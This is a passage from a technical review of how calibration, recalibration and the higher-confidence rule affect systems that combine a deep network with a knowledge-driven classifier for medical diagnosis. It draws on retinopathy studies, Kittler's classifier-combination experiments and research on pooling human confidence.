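Class weights, which make mistakes on rare grades count for more, shift the scores by an amount that is easy to calculate. Take a group of patients who look alike to the network, and let *p*ₖ be the share of them who have grade *k*. If training multiplies the penalty for that grade by *w*ₖ, the scores that minimise the penalty are

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}$$

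Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, weighted the training penalty for each grade by the inverse of its frequency. Their training collection had 999 photographs of moderate disease and 193 of severe disease, so each severe case counted about 5.2 times as much. If 80% of a group of similar-looking photographs showed moderate disease and 20% severe, a network that learned the weighted penalty perfectly would score each photograph 0.56 for severe disease and 0.44 for moderate.

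The 0.56 is no longer the chance that the diagnosis is right, which is 0.20, although a clinic might welcome the switch to "severe" because missing severe disease is worse than a wasted appointment. If a knowledge-driven classifier trained without weights predicts "moderate" at 0.55, the higher-confidence rule selects "severe" because 0.56 is higher. This could happen in KG-DG too, depending on how the researchers trained the other classifier.

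Showing the network rare cases more often has much the same effect. Albzour and Lam's sampler drew each carcinoma image about eight times as often as each normal one. They trained every network this way, so we can't tell from their results how much of the underconfidence came from the sampling.

Some developers create synthetic cases instead. A method called SMOTE takes a rare case and a similar one of the same class, and generates a new case between them. In XAI-MeD, Urooj and colleagues trained a knowledge-driven classifier to look for the source of epileptic seizures in brain scans. Each patient's scan splits into more than 110 components, of which only about five come from the seizure zone, so they used SMOTE to balance the two classes.

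A score of 0.90 from a classifier trained on balanced classes means odds of 9 to 1. If only 5 in 110 components are of the rare kind, the odds become 9 × 5/105, a probability of about 0.30. The true figure would differ somewhat with SMOTE, because its synthetic cases are not exact copies. Developers who know the class weights or sampling rates can largely undo the shift by dividing each class's score by that class's weight or sampling rate and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

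### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces a trained model's scores with better estimates of how often it is right. It requires patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used in training, because the model's accuracy on its training patients is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. If *z*ₖ is the logit for diagnosis *k*, the new probability is

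$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out patients. Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence score from 0.87 to 0.67.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and works when there are two possible answers:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

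Platt scaling suits weighted rule sums and certainty factors because its input *s* does not have to be a probability. With *a* = 6 and *b* = −3, for example, a rule sum of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.50 and a rule sum of 0.8 becomes 0.86. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling for two answers is Platt scaling with *b* fixed at zero. For more than two diagnoses, vector scaling gives each logit its own multiplier and shift, so the five retinopathy grades require fitting ten numbers.

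Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve. It finds the function *f* that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(p_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where *p*ᵢ is the model's score for patient *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *f* may never fall as the score rises. Suppose a developer sorts 100 patients by score into five groups of 20, and the model is right about 9, 12, 11, 14 and 16 of them. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them. The new scores are 0.45, 0.575 for both merged groups, 0.70 and 0.80.

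The flat steps also give many patients exactly the same score, which makes ties more common under the higher-confidence rule. KG-DG's formula chooses the network in every tie.

A recalibration method with more parameters needs more patients to fit them. Guo and colleagues recalibrated their 110-layer network with 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters because it lets every logit affect every class, raised the error to 0.255.

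Medical datasets are often much smaller. Albzour and Lam had 962 images. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth for testing and 15% of the remainder for calibration, or about 115 images, roughly nine of them carcinomas. That is enough to fit a single temperature but not a separate calibration curve for carcinoma.

Checking even one score takes a fair number of patients. If a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is as large as the gap between 0.67 and 0.75 in the opening example. Holding patients back also leaves fewer for training. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) avoids holding patients back by adding a calibration penalty while training networks that outline structures in scans. The best version of the penalty calibrated networks about as well as temperature scaling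 did.

### Measured results on medical data

In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) recalibrated five retinopathy graders on about 5,100 photographs and tested them on 10,263 others. The table shows their results alongside those for some of the networks above.

| Study | Task | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DUET-Net* | Brain tumours, three datasets | 0.041 to 0.072 | 0.013 to 0.023 |
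| Albzour and Lam | Cervical cells, three networks | 0.073 to 0.085 | 0.004 to 0.013 |
| Sulman and colleagues | Retinopathy, five networks | 0.173 to 0.270 | 0.055 to 0.149 |
| *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* | Parkinson's disease | 0.124 | 0.106 |
| *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* | Lung tissue | 0.247 | 0.327 |

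Temperature scaling made the retinopathy graders much better calibrated, but they were still poorly calibrated until vector scaling lowered the calibration error of all five to between 0.025 and 0.036. Guo and colleagues had found that vector scaling gave essentially the same result as a single temperature. The difference may arise because Sulman and colleagues trained with a class-weighted penalty, which shifts the scores of some grades more than others. A single temperature cannot reverse this because it treats all grades alike, but vector scaling can because it applies a separate shift to each grade.

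In the lung study, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. The network was already underconfident, but the temperature that minimised cross-entropy was 1.37, which lowered its confidence scores further. One possible reason is that cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a few can outweigh many correct answers given with low confidence. The researchers recommend choosing the temperature that minimises calibration error instead, and they expect that temperature to be below 1.

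Recalibration can lower the calibration error without improving other measures of the probabilities. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, scaling reduced the calibration error in eight of nine runs, but on the test images the cross-entropy and the Brier score (the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes) stayed the same or got slightly worse.

Small samples limit what recalibration can do. Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, used recordings of 156 people for Alzheimer's disease and 189 for depression. They fitted a rising curve made of straight segments, a compromise between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. For Alzheimer's disease, they had at most 31 people to fit the curve on. For a standard network, the calibration error fell only from 0.227 to 0.204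 for Alzheimer's disease and from 0.312 to 0.217 for depression.

Recalibration also assumes that new patients resemble the held-out ones, and it can fail at another hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found that recalibration raised confidence in wrong answers in that setting.

Developers who use the higher-confidence rule need to recalibrate both models. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) shows that raw scores can be misleading about which model's confidence is more trustworthy. It compared ordinary networks with networks trained to output an amount of evidence for each class. Before temperature scaling, the evidence-based networks had lower calibration errors (0.051 to 0.060, against 0.077 to 0.085). After each network was scaled with its own temperature, the ordinary networks had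 lower errors (0.025 to 0.031, against 0.039 to 0.044).

Recalibrating the models changes the combined system's answers, even though temperature scaling does not change the individual models' diagnoses. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) makes this point about averaging, and it also holds for the higher-confidence rule. When Albzour and Lam averaged three networks' probabilities, scaling raised the number of correct answers from 957 to 959 out of 962, although none of the three networks had become more accurate.

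### When the deep model is a language model

A language model writes its diagnosis as text, so it has no single softmax score for the whole diagnosis, and developers have to build a confidence score from something else. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which specialist models write reports on heart recordings and scans, and a general language model combines them. Each specialist's confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words (strictly, word fragments) it wrote. This measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the finding is to be correct. A model could put all its probability on one diagnosis but split it among several phrasings, which would lower its score.

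Wang and colleagues decided against multiplying the specialists' probabilities because that would require calibrated probabilities over a shared list of diagnoses, which free-text findings don't provide. The higher-confidence rule has a similar requirement.

The best available confidence estimates for such models are still weak. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 worked answers from six open-weight models to questions in medicine, law, finance and other fields, then tested more than ten ways of predicting which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method that best separated them gave the right one a higher score 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different method had the lowest calibration error, 0.148. Both figures are averages across all the fields.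 The models are small (4 to 33 billion parameters), so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. A developer who wants to choose between a language model and a knowledge-driven classifier by comparing their confidence would still need to measure how reliable the language model's estimates are first.

### Two calibrated models can still produce the wrong winner

Suppose recalibration works perfectly on both models. The rule can still choose badly, because calibration is a statement about averages. Take 200 patients in two groups of 100, and suppose the models score and perform as follows:

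| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Network right about | 100 | 80 |
| Knowledge-driven classifier's score | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Knowledge-driven classifier right about | 60 | 85 |

The network gives every diagnosis a confidence of 0.90 and is correct for 180 of 200 patients, so it is calibrated. The knowledge-driven classifier is also calibrated, because it is correct for 60% of the patients it scores at 0.60 and 85% of those it scores at 0.85. The higher-confidence rule always chooses the network and gets 180 patients right, whereas using the network in group X and the knowledge-driven classifier in group Y would get 185 right.

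Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't help with those five patients, because the scores are already calibrated. Making the network's calibration worse would help. If all its scores were lowered to 0.80, the network would be underconfident, but it would still have the higher score in group X and would now have the lower one in group Y, so the rule would get all 185 right. Good calibration is a sensible aim for each model separately, but it is not quite what the rule requires.

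Choosing the more confident model would be the best possible rule if each score were the probability that its model is right, given both models' outputs. Here, the network is always right when the knowledge-driven classifier's score is 0.60, but only 80% of the time when that score is 0.85. The network's own score does not reflect this difference. Recalibrating each model separately does not use the two scores together, but a trained combiner can.

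Ordinary calibration checks would not expose the problem either. A low average error can hide large errors at particular confidence levels. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* reports a language model for coding clinical documents with an expected calibration error of 1.4 percentage points, but an error of 30.9 points in its worst confidence bin. In the two-group example, even checking each bin separately would show no error.

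If developers know which group a patient belongs to, they can recalibrate separately for each group. The network's scores would become 1.00 in group X and 0.80 in group Y, and the rule would get 185 patients right. To be reasonably sure of a five-point difference between the models, developers would need several hundred held-out patients from group Y. They would also need to know each patient's group before the diagnosis, which is possible when groups are defined by camera or clinic but not when they are defined by disease grade. Biswas and colleagues' network was badly overconfident on mild retinopathy, but developers can't fit a separate temperature for mild cases because the grade is what the software has to determine.

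## When a confident model overrides a more accurate one

A system that uses the higher-confidence rule can be less accurate than one of its two models. With the two calibrated models above, the rule lost only five correct diagnoses in 200. With an overconfident network, it can lose far more, and developers can measure the loss by running both models on patients whose diagnoses they already know.

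### Counting the cases that matter

The scores can't affect accuracy when both models are right, because the models then give the same diagnosis. They can't affect it when both are wrong either, although a clinic may still care which wrong answer it gets. That leaves the patients whom exactly one model diagnoses correctly. The accuracy of the combined system is

$$A = B + kK + nN$$

*B* is the share of patients that both models diagnose correctly, *K* is the share that only the knowledge-driven classifier does, and *N* is the share that only the network does. The classifier has the higher score in a fraction *k* of the *K* cases, and the network has the higher score in a fraction *n* of the *N* cases. The remaining *K* and *N* cases are harmful overrides, in which the rule discards a correct diagnosis because the wrong model was more confident.

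Suppose a developer tests both models on 1,000 patients. The network is overconfident. It has the higher confidence score in 80% of the cases that only the network gets right, and also in 80% of the cases that only the knowledge-based model gets right.

| Which model is right | Patients | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 430 | 430 |
| Only the knowledge-driven classifier | 310 | 62 |
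| Only the network | 70 | 56 |
| Neither | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 548 |

The knowledge-driven classifier alone gets 740 patients right and the network alone gets 500. The combined system gets 548, which is 192 fewer than the classifier alone. Choosing between the two at random whenever they disagree would get about 620 right. The rule does worse than that because it usually picks the network in disputed cases, where the network is usually wrong.

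The rule beats the knowledge-driven classifier only if the network's rescues outnumber the harmful overrides of the classifier:

$$nN > (1-k)K$$

In this example, the network can correct the classifier's diagnosis for at most 70 patients, but it could override a correct diagnosis for as many as 310. Even if the network has the higher score in all 70 cases that it alone gets right, the combination is more accurate than the classifier alone only if the classifier has the higher score in more than 77% of the 310 cases that only the classifier gets right.

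There is another way to see how demanding this is. Of the 380 patients whom exactly one model gets right, the classifier is right about 310, or 82%. Software that ignored the scores and always used the classifier would therefore choose correctly 82% of the time. Comparing scores is worthwhile only if it does better than that. In general, the comparison must pick the right model in more than this share of such cases:

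$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{G}{2D}$$

*G* is the gap in accuracy between the two models, and *D* is the share of patients whom exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, choosing the more confident one improves accuracy when it picks the correct model for more than 50% of the patients in *D*. If *D* is 20%, a gap of 5 percentage points raises that threshold to 62.5%, and a gap of 10 points raises it to 75%. At 20 points, the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong, so combining them cannot improve on the stronger model.

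To find *D*, a developer needs both models' results and scores for each patient. Overall accuracies aren't enough, because if the models get 740 and 500 patients right, there could be anywhere from 0 to 260 patients whom only the network gets right.

The rule can also fail when each model is always more confident in its correct diagnoses than in its wrong ones. Suppose the network scores 0.95 on every correct diagnosis and 0.88 on every wrong one, while the classifier scores 0.80 when right and 0.60 when wrong. The network's lowest score is above the classifier's highest, so the rule always reports the network's diagnosis and gets 500 patients right. Recalibration would fix this artificial case by changing 0.95 and 0.80 to 1.00, and 0.88 and 0.60 to zero. The rule would then get 810 right, the most that any method of choosing between the two models could.

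### With two possible diagnoses, averaging changes nothing

Averaging the two models' probabilities does not stop a confident model from overriding a more accurate one when there are only two possible diagnoses, such as "refer" and "do not refer". In that case, the average always leads to the same decision as the higher-confidence rule.

Let *p* be the network's probability that the patient needs a referral, and *q* the knowledge-driven classifier's. Under the higher-confidence rule, the software refers the patient if the larger of *p* and *q* exceeds the larger of 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. The larger of those last two is 1 minus the smaller of *p* and *q*, so the condition becomes

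$$\max(p,q) + \min(p,q) > 1$$

The larger and smaller of the two probabilities add up to *p* + *q*, so this condition is the same as *p* + *q* > 1. Averaging refers the patient if (*p* + *q*)/2 > 1/2, which is also the same condition. Multiplying the probabilities, another common method, refers the patient if *pq* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The right side expands to 1 − *p* − *q* + *pq*, and cancelling *pq* from both sides gives *p* + *q* > 1 again.

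Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.10 probability of needing a referral and the classifier gives 0.80. Because these sum to less than 1, choosing the more confident model, averaging the probabilities and multiplying them all lead to no referral. The network is more confident, with 0.90 against referral compared with the classifier's 0.80 in favor. The average probability of needing a referral is 0.45, and the products are 0.08 for referral and 0.18 against. If the network was overconfident and the patient has referable disease, averaging makes the same harmful error as choosing the more confident model.

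(The result for multiplication assumes that the two diagnoses are equally common. The full version of that method divides by how common each diagnosis is, which moves its cut-off when they differ.)

In the "greedy" setting of *PlncRNA-HDeep*, which uses the higher-confidence rule, two networks together classified RNA molecules more accurately than either did alone. A plain average of their outputs would have made the same decisions, apart from ties, because there were only two classes.

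With three or more possible diagnoses, averaging and the higher-confidence rule can give different results, because averaging can report a grade that neither model ranked first. If the network gives three grades probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the classifier gives them 0, 0.48 and 0.52, the higher-confidence rule reports the first grade and averaging reports the second.

Averaging gives less protection when the network is very overconfident. If the network's probabilities were 0.98, 0.02 and 0, the averages would be 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26, and the first grade would win under both methods. A grade that one model scores at 1.00 can lose under averaging only if a third model is included, because with two models the probabilities for that grade add up to at least 1 and those for any other grade add up to at most 1.

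### The maximum rule as an approximation

The probability theory behind the higher-confidence rule also gives reasons to doubt it when the models disagree. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives the maximum rule, which for two models is the higher-confidence rule, in three steps. The derivation starts from an ideal system that chooses the diagnosis with the highest probability given all the models' combined evidence. Estimating that probability directly is rarely practical because it requires knowing how every piece of evidence varies with every other.

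Their first step assumes that the models' evidence is independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The ideal system then chooses the diagnosis *c* with the highest value of

$$P(c)^{-(R-1)} \prod_{i=1}^{R} P(c \mid x_i)$$

In this formula, called the product rule, *R* is the number of models, *P*(*c*) is how common the diagnosis is, and *P*(*c* | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that model *i* assigns to it from its own evidence *x*ᵢ. The rule's independence assumption is doubtful for a system like KG-DG, where both models work from the same photograph.

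The second step assumes that no model's evidence moves the probability far from its starting value. Each model's probability is then *P*(*c*)(1 + δᵢ), where δᵢ is small. Multiplying out the product and dropping every term that contains two or more δs leaves a sum:

$$(1-R)\,P(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} P(c \mid x_i)$$

Kittler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will be unrealistic in most applications. If five grades are equally common, each has a starting probability of 0.20. If a model then gives one of them 0.93, the δ for that grade is 3.65, which is not small.

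The third step replaces the sum with *R* times its largest term. When all diagnoses are equally common, the first part of the formula is the same for each and drops out, leaving the maximum rule, which chooses the diagnosis with the highest probability from any model. An average can't exceed its largest term, so this step replaces the average with an upper limit. The two are equal only when all the models give a diagnosis the same probability. If one model gives it 0.95 and the other gives 0.05, the average is 0.50 and the upper limit is 0.95. The approximation is therefore least accurate when the models disagree strongly, which are the only cases where a system needs a rule for choosing between them.

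None of this proves that the rule performs badly. The sum rule also depends on the unrealistic second step, and it did very well in the experiments.

### Two tests in which the sum rule beat the maximum rule

Kittler and colleagues first tried to verify people's identities from a frontal photograph of the face, its profile, and a recording of the person speaking. They had data on 37 people, each recorded five times over a month. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the acceptance threshold is set so that the system rejects genuine people as often as it accepts impostors. It was 1.4% for the voice system, 8.5% for the profile system and 12.2% for the frontal face system.

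The researchers' second test used handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had collected from dead-letter envelopes. They trained four classifiers on 18,468 digits and tested them on 2,213 others. A hidden Markov model, which treats the image's rows and columns as a sequence, got 94.77% right. A Gaussian classifier, which fits a multidimensional bell curve to each digit's pixels, got 93.93%. A small neural network got 93.2%, and a classifier that analysed each digit's lines, curves and loops got 90.85%.

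| Method | Identity test, errors | Digit test, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Maximum rule | 12.2% | 93.93% |
| Sum rule | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Product rule | 1.4% | 84.69% |

The maximum rule was worse than the best single model in both tests, and far worse in the identity test, where its error rate was 12.2% against the voice system's 1.4%. That gap is too large to dismiss as luck. The sum rule's lead over the voice system in the same test, 0.7% against 1.4%, may be luck, because with only 37 genuine claims the difference amounts to less than one person. The digit test is large enough to show a clear advantage for the sum rule.

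In each test, the maximum rule's result also exactly matches that of a weaker member. Its 12.2% error rate is the same as the frontal face system's, and its 93.93% accuracy is the same as the Gaussian classifier's. Kittler and colleagues don't comment on this. A likely explanation is that one member in each test nearly always had the highest score, so the maximum rule repeated that member's answers, as in the example where the network's scores ran from 0.88 to 0.95.

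Their paper gives some evidence for this in the digit test. It lists the classifiers' scores for 20 digits that the hidden Markov model got wrong and the sum rule got right. The Gaussian classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 1.00 in 16 cases, 0.97 or 0.99 in two, and 0.04 and 0.00 in the other two, where it had put nearly all its probability on wrong answers. It seems to have been almost certain even when it was wrong. Under the maximum rule, the other classifiers could at best tie with a score of 1.00.

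One handwritten 7 shows why the sum rule worked better. The Gaussian classifier and the hidden Markov model gave 7 a probability of 0.00, but the structural classifier gave it 1.00 and the neural network 0.92. No other digit had a higher total.

The 20 digits are not a random sample, because the researchers selected cases that the sum rule had corrected. No such list exists for the identity test, but its three systems calculated their scores in unrelated ways. The face score measured how well a photograph overlapped with a stored template, the profile score used the distance between two outlines, and the voice score mapped a ratio of speech probabilities to the range from 0 to 1, so there is no reason to expect 0.8 to mean the same thing in all three.

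Kittler and colleagues attribute the sum rule's success to its lower sensitivity to errors in the probabilities. If the correct probabilities for a diagnosis are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but the last model reports 0.01, the product falls by 90%, while the sum falls only from 2.80 to 2.71, about 3%. This also explains the product rule's poor result on digits, where a single zero was enough to rule out the right answer.

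They didn't extend the analysis to the maximum rule, which tends to favor models whose scores are too high. Suppose two models' diagnoses each have a 70% chance of being right, and each score is independently 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal probability. The scores are correct on average, but the higher one is 90% unless both are too low, so the rule picks an overestimate in three cases out of four.

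The sum rule will probably help a diagnostic system with only two models less than it helped in these tests. When three or four models are combined, the others can outweigh one that is confidently wrong, but with only two, a score near 1.00 nearly always wins even under averaging, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

### A bad model does harm only if it is confident

*Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) comes closer to isolating the cause. Robert Duin, who was also in Kittler's group, and his colleagues took 2,000 digits from the maps of a Dutch utility company, described each digit in four ways, and trained one classifier on each description. One description, based on measures called Zernike moments, doesn't change when a digit is rotated, so a classifier that uses it can't tell a 6 from a 9.

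In three of their experiments, the classifiers were nearest-neighbour models, which compare a new digit with stored examples and give the highest score to the digit whose examples are closest. The models differ in whether they measure the distance to the first, second or fifth nearest example of each digit. The numbers in the Zernike description had very different scales, so the largest ones dominated the distances. The researchers ran the test with those raw numbers, then again after rescaling them to equal variance. The table shows error rates.

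| Neighbour used | Zernike numbers | Zernike model alone | Best single model | Maximum rule | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Raw | 23.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| First | Rescaled | 18.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Second | Raw | 23.7% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 3.8% |
| Second | Rescaled | 17.0% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Fifth | Raw | 27.0% | 3.7% | 25.5% | 4.9% |
| Fifth | Rescaled | 17.1% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 2.1% |

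With the raw numbers, the maximum rule had an error rate of 18% to 26%, compared with about 3% for the best single model. When the researchers rescaled only the Zernike model, one of the four, the combined error fell by between a third and two thirds. The Zernike model became more accurate, but its error rate fell by less than the combined system's in all three experiments. Its scores probably became less extreme as well. Even after the rescaling, the maximum rule made more errors than the best single model in every experiment.

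Another of their experiments used a different kind of classifier, which first compresses the description and then fits bell curves to the result. With the raw Zernike numbers, this model got 90% of the digits wrong, no better than guessing among ten. Yet the maximum rule had an error rate of 4.0%, slightly better than the 4.2% of the best single model. The failed model presumably gave every digit a similar probability, so it almost never had the highest score. van Breukelen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for another of their tests, where weak classifiers of this general type gave probabilities close to the priors and so had little influence.

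When a system chooses the answer of the more confident model, a weak model's confidence scores can matter more than its accuracy. A model that was wrong 90% of the time did not harm the combined system, but one that was wrong 23% to 27% of the time severely degraded its performance.

The maximum rule's best results on digits came from the same experiments. When all four members were ordinary Gaussian classifiers, the rule had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 5.2% for the best single member. With a fourth type of classifier, whose scores the researchers had fitted to the data with a logistic curve, the error rates were 5.5% and 7.8%. In both cases, every member produced its scores by the same method, and no member was wildly confident. The mean rule still did slightly better, with error rates of 3.1% and 4.6%.

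Duin returned to the problem in 2002, in a paper on whether to train the step that combines classifiers. Duin wrote that choosing the most confident classifier fails, though it seems natural, if some classifiers have fitted their training data too closely. Those classifiers become overconfident and can dominate the result without being more accurate. The warning applies to a deep network paired with a small knowledge-driven classifier, but the knowledge-driven classifier could also be the overconfident one if it uses many boosted trees.

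### The case from human judgment

The best evidence in favour of the rule comes from experiments on people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch that stood out. Each person answered alone, and if the answers differed, the pair talked until they agreed. Pairs did better than either member alone when both were nearly equally good at spotting the patch, but worse than the better member when one was much better than the other. Bahrami and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people accurately tell each other how confident they are.

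In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked whether the conversation was necessary. In the first study, students did the same kind of task alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then grouped them into 19 virtual pairs and applied the higher-confidence rule, taking the answer of the more confident member on each trial.

The better members of the pairs were right 67.8% of the time, the weaker members 67.0%, and the more confident answers 69.9%. The rule beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person and taking the most confident of the three answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. A second study asked 60 students which of two European countries was larger or had more people. Compared with the better member, the rule raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.4% on area and from 79.7% to 82.0% on population.

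The gains are real but small, and confidence didn't have to be a very good guide to produce them. Koriat's supplementary figures imply that the members of a pair disagreed on about 99 of the 256 trials in the first study. Combined with the accuracies, this means the more confident person was right in only about 56% of the disagreements. That was enough to beat the better member because the two were almost equally accurate, so the rule needed to choose correctly only about 51% of the time. For the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 56% would be far short of the required 82%.

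Koriat had made the partners nearly equal in accuracy by pairing people with similar scores. He also adjusted everyone's confidence ratings to have the same average and spread, so that a habitually bold person could not win every disagreement. The results of the first two studies were similar without that adjustment. A developer can't simply copy the adjustment, because it is reasonable only when both partners are about equally accurate. Giving the same average confidence to models that are right 74% and 50% of the time would build in the overconfidence that causes the problem.

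### When most people are wrong

In his third study, Koriat looked for conditions in which the rule fails. Students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area, and many of the pairs were chosen to mislead. Koriat separated the pairs that most students got right from those that most got wrong.

| | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
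|---|---|---|---|
| Items most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% | about 79% |
| Items most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, following the more confident person was worse than relying on either person alone, and following the less confident one was best. A study of general knowledge questions showed a similar pattern, although the loss on misleading questions may have been due to chance. For example, when two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

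Koriat (2015) explains this by proposing that people call to mind a sample of cues, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel more confident the more consistently the cues favour it. People share most of their cues, so confidence follows the answer most people would give. That answer is usually right if the cues are sound, but if they are misleading, a person who draws a consistent sample of them is confident and wrong. Choosing the more confident person's answer therefore strengthens whichever tendency the individuals already have, an effect Koriat calls amplification in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

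Diagnostic models can have the same problem with patients who look like members of another group, though they don't recall cues as people do. A retina with one faint microaneurysm resembles a healthy one in almost every respect. A model that responds to the overall picture will be confident that the retina is healthy, while a model that detects the spot may well be unsure about it. The network of Biswas and colleagues was more confident on the mild cases it got wrong than on those it got right, just as Koriat's participants were on misleading items.

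Medical experts show the pattern too. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* examined experts who judged the same medical images twice, months apart. When an expert's two diagnoses differed, keeping the more confident one improved accuracy on cases that most experts got right and reduced it on cases that most got wrong. Nobody can sort cases this way before knowing the correct diagnosis, so the rule's value depends on how many of the hard cases mislead most experts.

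On an ordinary mix of cases, choosing the more confident answer can gain more accuracy than it loses. Hasan and Trueblood (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, had students and medical professionals classify images of cells as cancerous or not, seeing each image twice. Keeping the more confident of the two answers made both groups more accurate. But a second look by the same person adds only limited information. In Koriat's fifth study, students repeated the line and shape tasks after a week. On the items most people got right, choosing the more confident answer was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the average of the two sessions. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 for answers from two different people.

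### Doctors of unequal skill

In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested the rule on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that over 140 doctors had made independently. They used a computer to put the doctors into groups, then compared the accuracy of each group's best doctor with that of two ways of pooling: taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis, and taking a majority vote. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, pooling beat the best doctor only if the doctors were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best member. This was true for groups of different sizes, whether the best doctor was outstanding or merely good.

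The condition derived for two models also applies to two doctors. As the gap in accuracy grows, choosing the more confident doctor has to be right more often to beat always following the more accurate one, and human confidence is seldom that reliable. A wide gap also does harm because the weaker doctor has fewer correct answers to contribute.

Confidence was a particularly poor guide in general practice. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) studied 260 doctors who diagnosed written cases and 30 who saw actors playing patients. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis improved accuracy only marginally, while votes that counted every doctor equally improved it substantially. More confident doctors were more often right about the written cases, but the study found no association between confidence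 and accuracy among those who saw the actors. Doctors in both groups rarely reported low confidence, so there was little difference in confidence to choose by. A vote needs at least three opinions to settle a disagreement, so a system with two models can't use this alternative.

Pooling still makes sense when nobody knows who is better. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine were more accurate than their average member, though not always more accurate than their best. With two models, the higher-confidence rule beats their average accuracy if it picks the correct model in more than half of the cases where exactly one is right. But developers who have tested both models on the same patients know which is more accurate, so the fair comparison for the rule is the better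 model alone.

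## What the diabetic retinopathy experiments show

Urooj and colleagues tested KG-DG's two models, a knowledge-driven classifier and a deep network, separately and combined on four public collections of retinal photographs. They trained the models on one collection, tested them on the other three, and repeated this for each collection, for a total of twelve tests. The classifier was more accurate than the network in eleven of them. Combining the models was sometimes more accurate than using either one alone, but on average the classifier alone did better than the combination.

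### The four collections

The collections are APTOS (3,662 photographs), EyePACS (88,702), Messidor, also called Messidor-1 (1,200), and Messidor-2 (1,744). The photographs come from different clinics and cameras, and some are out of focus or badly lit. Galappaththige, Kuruppu and Khan had already tested many other networks on these collections in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2023), and Urooj and colleagues compare KG-DG with those results.

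About 74% of the EyePACS photographs show no retinopathy, so a program that called every retina healthy would be about 74% accurate on EyePACS. The best version of KG-DG trained on a single collection scored lower, at 72.8%.

Messidor has no photographs graded as proliferative (grade 4). Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, point out that it also lacks the new vessels that define that grade. Models trained only on Messidor have no examples of grade 4 to learn from, so they presumably misgrade every grade 4 patient in other datasets.

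Graders may also have applied the scale differently in different collections. LIV4D's *MAPLES-DR Dataset Description* presents new diagnoses for nearly 200 Messidor photographs and describes them as closer to international standards than the original ones. Some apparent errors in tests involving Messidor could therefore be differences in grading convention.

### Results by training collection

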